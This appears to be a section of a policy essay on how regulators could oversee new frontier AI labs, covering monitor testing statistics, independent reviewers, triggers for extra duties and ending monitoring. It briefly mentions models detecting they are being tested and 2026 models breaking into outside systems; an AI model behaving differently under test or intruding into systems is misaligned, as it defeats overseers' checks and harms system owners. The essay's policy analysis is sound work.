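A new lab can close some of the evidence gap with established developers by spending money on tests. Suppose it builds a monitor to catch misbehaving agents, and the monitor passes all 100 staged tests. By the statistical rule of three, the lab can be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses no more than about 3 percent of such cases. After 3,000 clean tests, which a new lab could stage within weeks, that limit would fall to 0.1 percent. If agents misbehaved seriously 100 times a year, the upper limit on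 expected misses would fall from three a year to one every ten years. However, staged tests may not resemble real misbehaviour, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested, so an established developer with records of real incidents still has an advantage that a new lab cannot buy.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for labs whose models are still behind the leading ones. It starts with tests that need few resources and adds stronger measures as a model passes set thresholds. The lab could use it for the first two stages of the compute ceiling but would need the full measures before the third.

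### Who could review the case

Someone other than the lab, such as a government agency, a licensed private assessor or an insurer, has to judge whether its safety case holds. Belfield envisages independent assessors, perhaps from a market of third-party auditors. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes regulating the most advanced AI through a new British regulator with flexible principles instead of detailed rules. These principles would accommodate unusual designs but give a new lab less guidance on what the regulator would accept.

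*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among its principles for a federal law. The evaluators would work inside a company with employee-like access. Embedding them could help more at a new lab than at an established one, because a new lab has few past records for a visiting auditor to read. Six reviewers for three months, at a generous $1 million a year each, would cost $1.5 million, about 1 percent of the price of the run. The harder part may be finding six qualified people who don't work for the lab or its competitors.

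The review should also cover the first internal use of the finished model. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. At $50 million a month, a 90-day wait would cost this lab up to $150 million. The cost would be lower if the lab could keep working with older models. Safety staff could use the wait to test the new one. Some critics consider any delay inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

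### Deciding which labs are new

A law that imposes extra duties on new developers must specify what fact about a firm triggers them. Each possible trigger measures something slightly different, and a lab could evade any of them.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company age | Easy to check | May lapse before the first frontier run | Buy an older company |
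| Frontier models already run | Measures relevant experience | Credit remains after the team leaves | Count minor versions as separate models |
| Spending | Applies before there is revenue | Measures size, not newness | Have a partner pay, or swap shares for computing power |
| Growth | Detects sudden strain on staff and controls | Needs a threshold that suits small and large firms | Expand just below the threshold, or through affiliates |
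| Staff record | Recognises experienced founders | Hard to judge, and hiring dilutes it | Hire a famous adviser who does little |

A new lab may spend years on research before its first large run, so its age is the worst trigger for stricter rules. The number of frontier models it has already run is the best main trigger because it comes closest to measuring the evidence a new lab lacks. The law should count only models that differ substantially from one another and that outsiders have tested. It should also disregard changes of company name and ownership, since trucking firms have used new registrations to escape their records.

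Rapid growth works well as a second trigger for review. A new lab that went from 25,000 chips to 100,000 within six months would face new reviews, and so would an established developer that grew as fast. Staff experience is better suited to adjusting reviews than triggering them. A regulator might shorten a review if the people in charge of security and testing had done those jobs before, but it should not waive the tests. Spending could determine how often inspectors visit, because it roughly indicates how much work a lab is doing.

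### Ending the monitoring period

The regulator should not end monitoring just because the lab has a clean record. If two training runs each had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither did. The regulator would learn more from things that happen often enough to measure, such as forecasts, drills and attempted break-ins.

The lab might leave monitoring once it had trained two frontier models and used each internally for at least six months. For both models, the test results would have to fall within the range the lab had predicted, and security testers hired to break in would have to fail to reach the weights. Requiring a public release would be a mistake, because a company such as Safe Superintelligence might then never finish its monitoring period, or might release a model just to qualify.

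The regulator could lift the duties in stages, removing the compute ceiling first and keeping the more frequent inspections for another year. Ending every duty on one day would repeat a weakness of the American bank rules, under which failures often came after the early limits had lapsed. A change of owner, the loss of most of the safety staff or a very fast expansion could restart part of the process. To stop officials from monitoring a lab indefinitely, the law could require them to give written reasons after three years and let the lab appeal.

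### One rule for every developer

The best argument for treating all developers alike is that a given model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. If a $3 million barrier halves the risk, an established company should build it too. In 2026, models from the most experienced developers broke into outside systems, so experience does not justify a lower standard. A single rule would also remove the need to define a new firm and prevent most of the evasions in the table. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones.

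Applying the same rule to new and established labs would not end complaints about incumbents. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says that rules for frontier labs let existing companies write the requirements and shut out everyone else. He was attacking Amodei's plan, which does not impose an extra duty on newcomers, but his objection would apply even more strongly to a plan that did.

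The reply is that two developers can train the same model and still differ in how much damage they can pay for and what they can prove. A company with $100 billion in assets would bear the whole cost of a $10 billion disaster, so it has a financial reason, which the new lab lacks, to buy the $3 million barrier without being told to. The established company can also show how its earlier predictions turned out. If the regulator accepts the same written promises from both, it takes a bigger risk with the new lab.

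That reply justifies asking the lab for more evidence, but it does not require a separate law for new firms. A common rule could require every developer to show that it has the assets or insurance to pay for a set amount of harm. The rule could also limit each training run to about three times the compute of the largest model the developer has already put through outside tests. Google would probably meet the financial test easily and rarely be constrained by the compute limit, while the lab would have to buy insurance and increase its compute in stages.

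Rules of this kind, which apply equally to all developers, work only if officials can judge each developer's evidence. A regulator with few qualified staff might have to use a cruder rule, such as automatic extra inspections for a developer's first two frontier models. Such a rule would sometimes burden a careful newcomer for no benefit, but officials could apply it without first assessing how careful each developer was.
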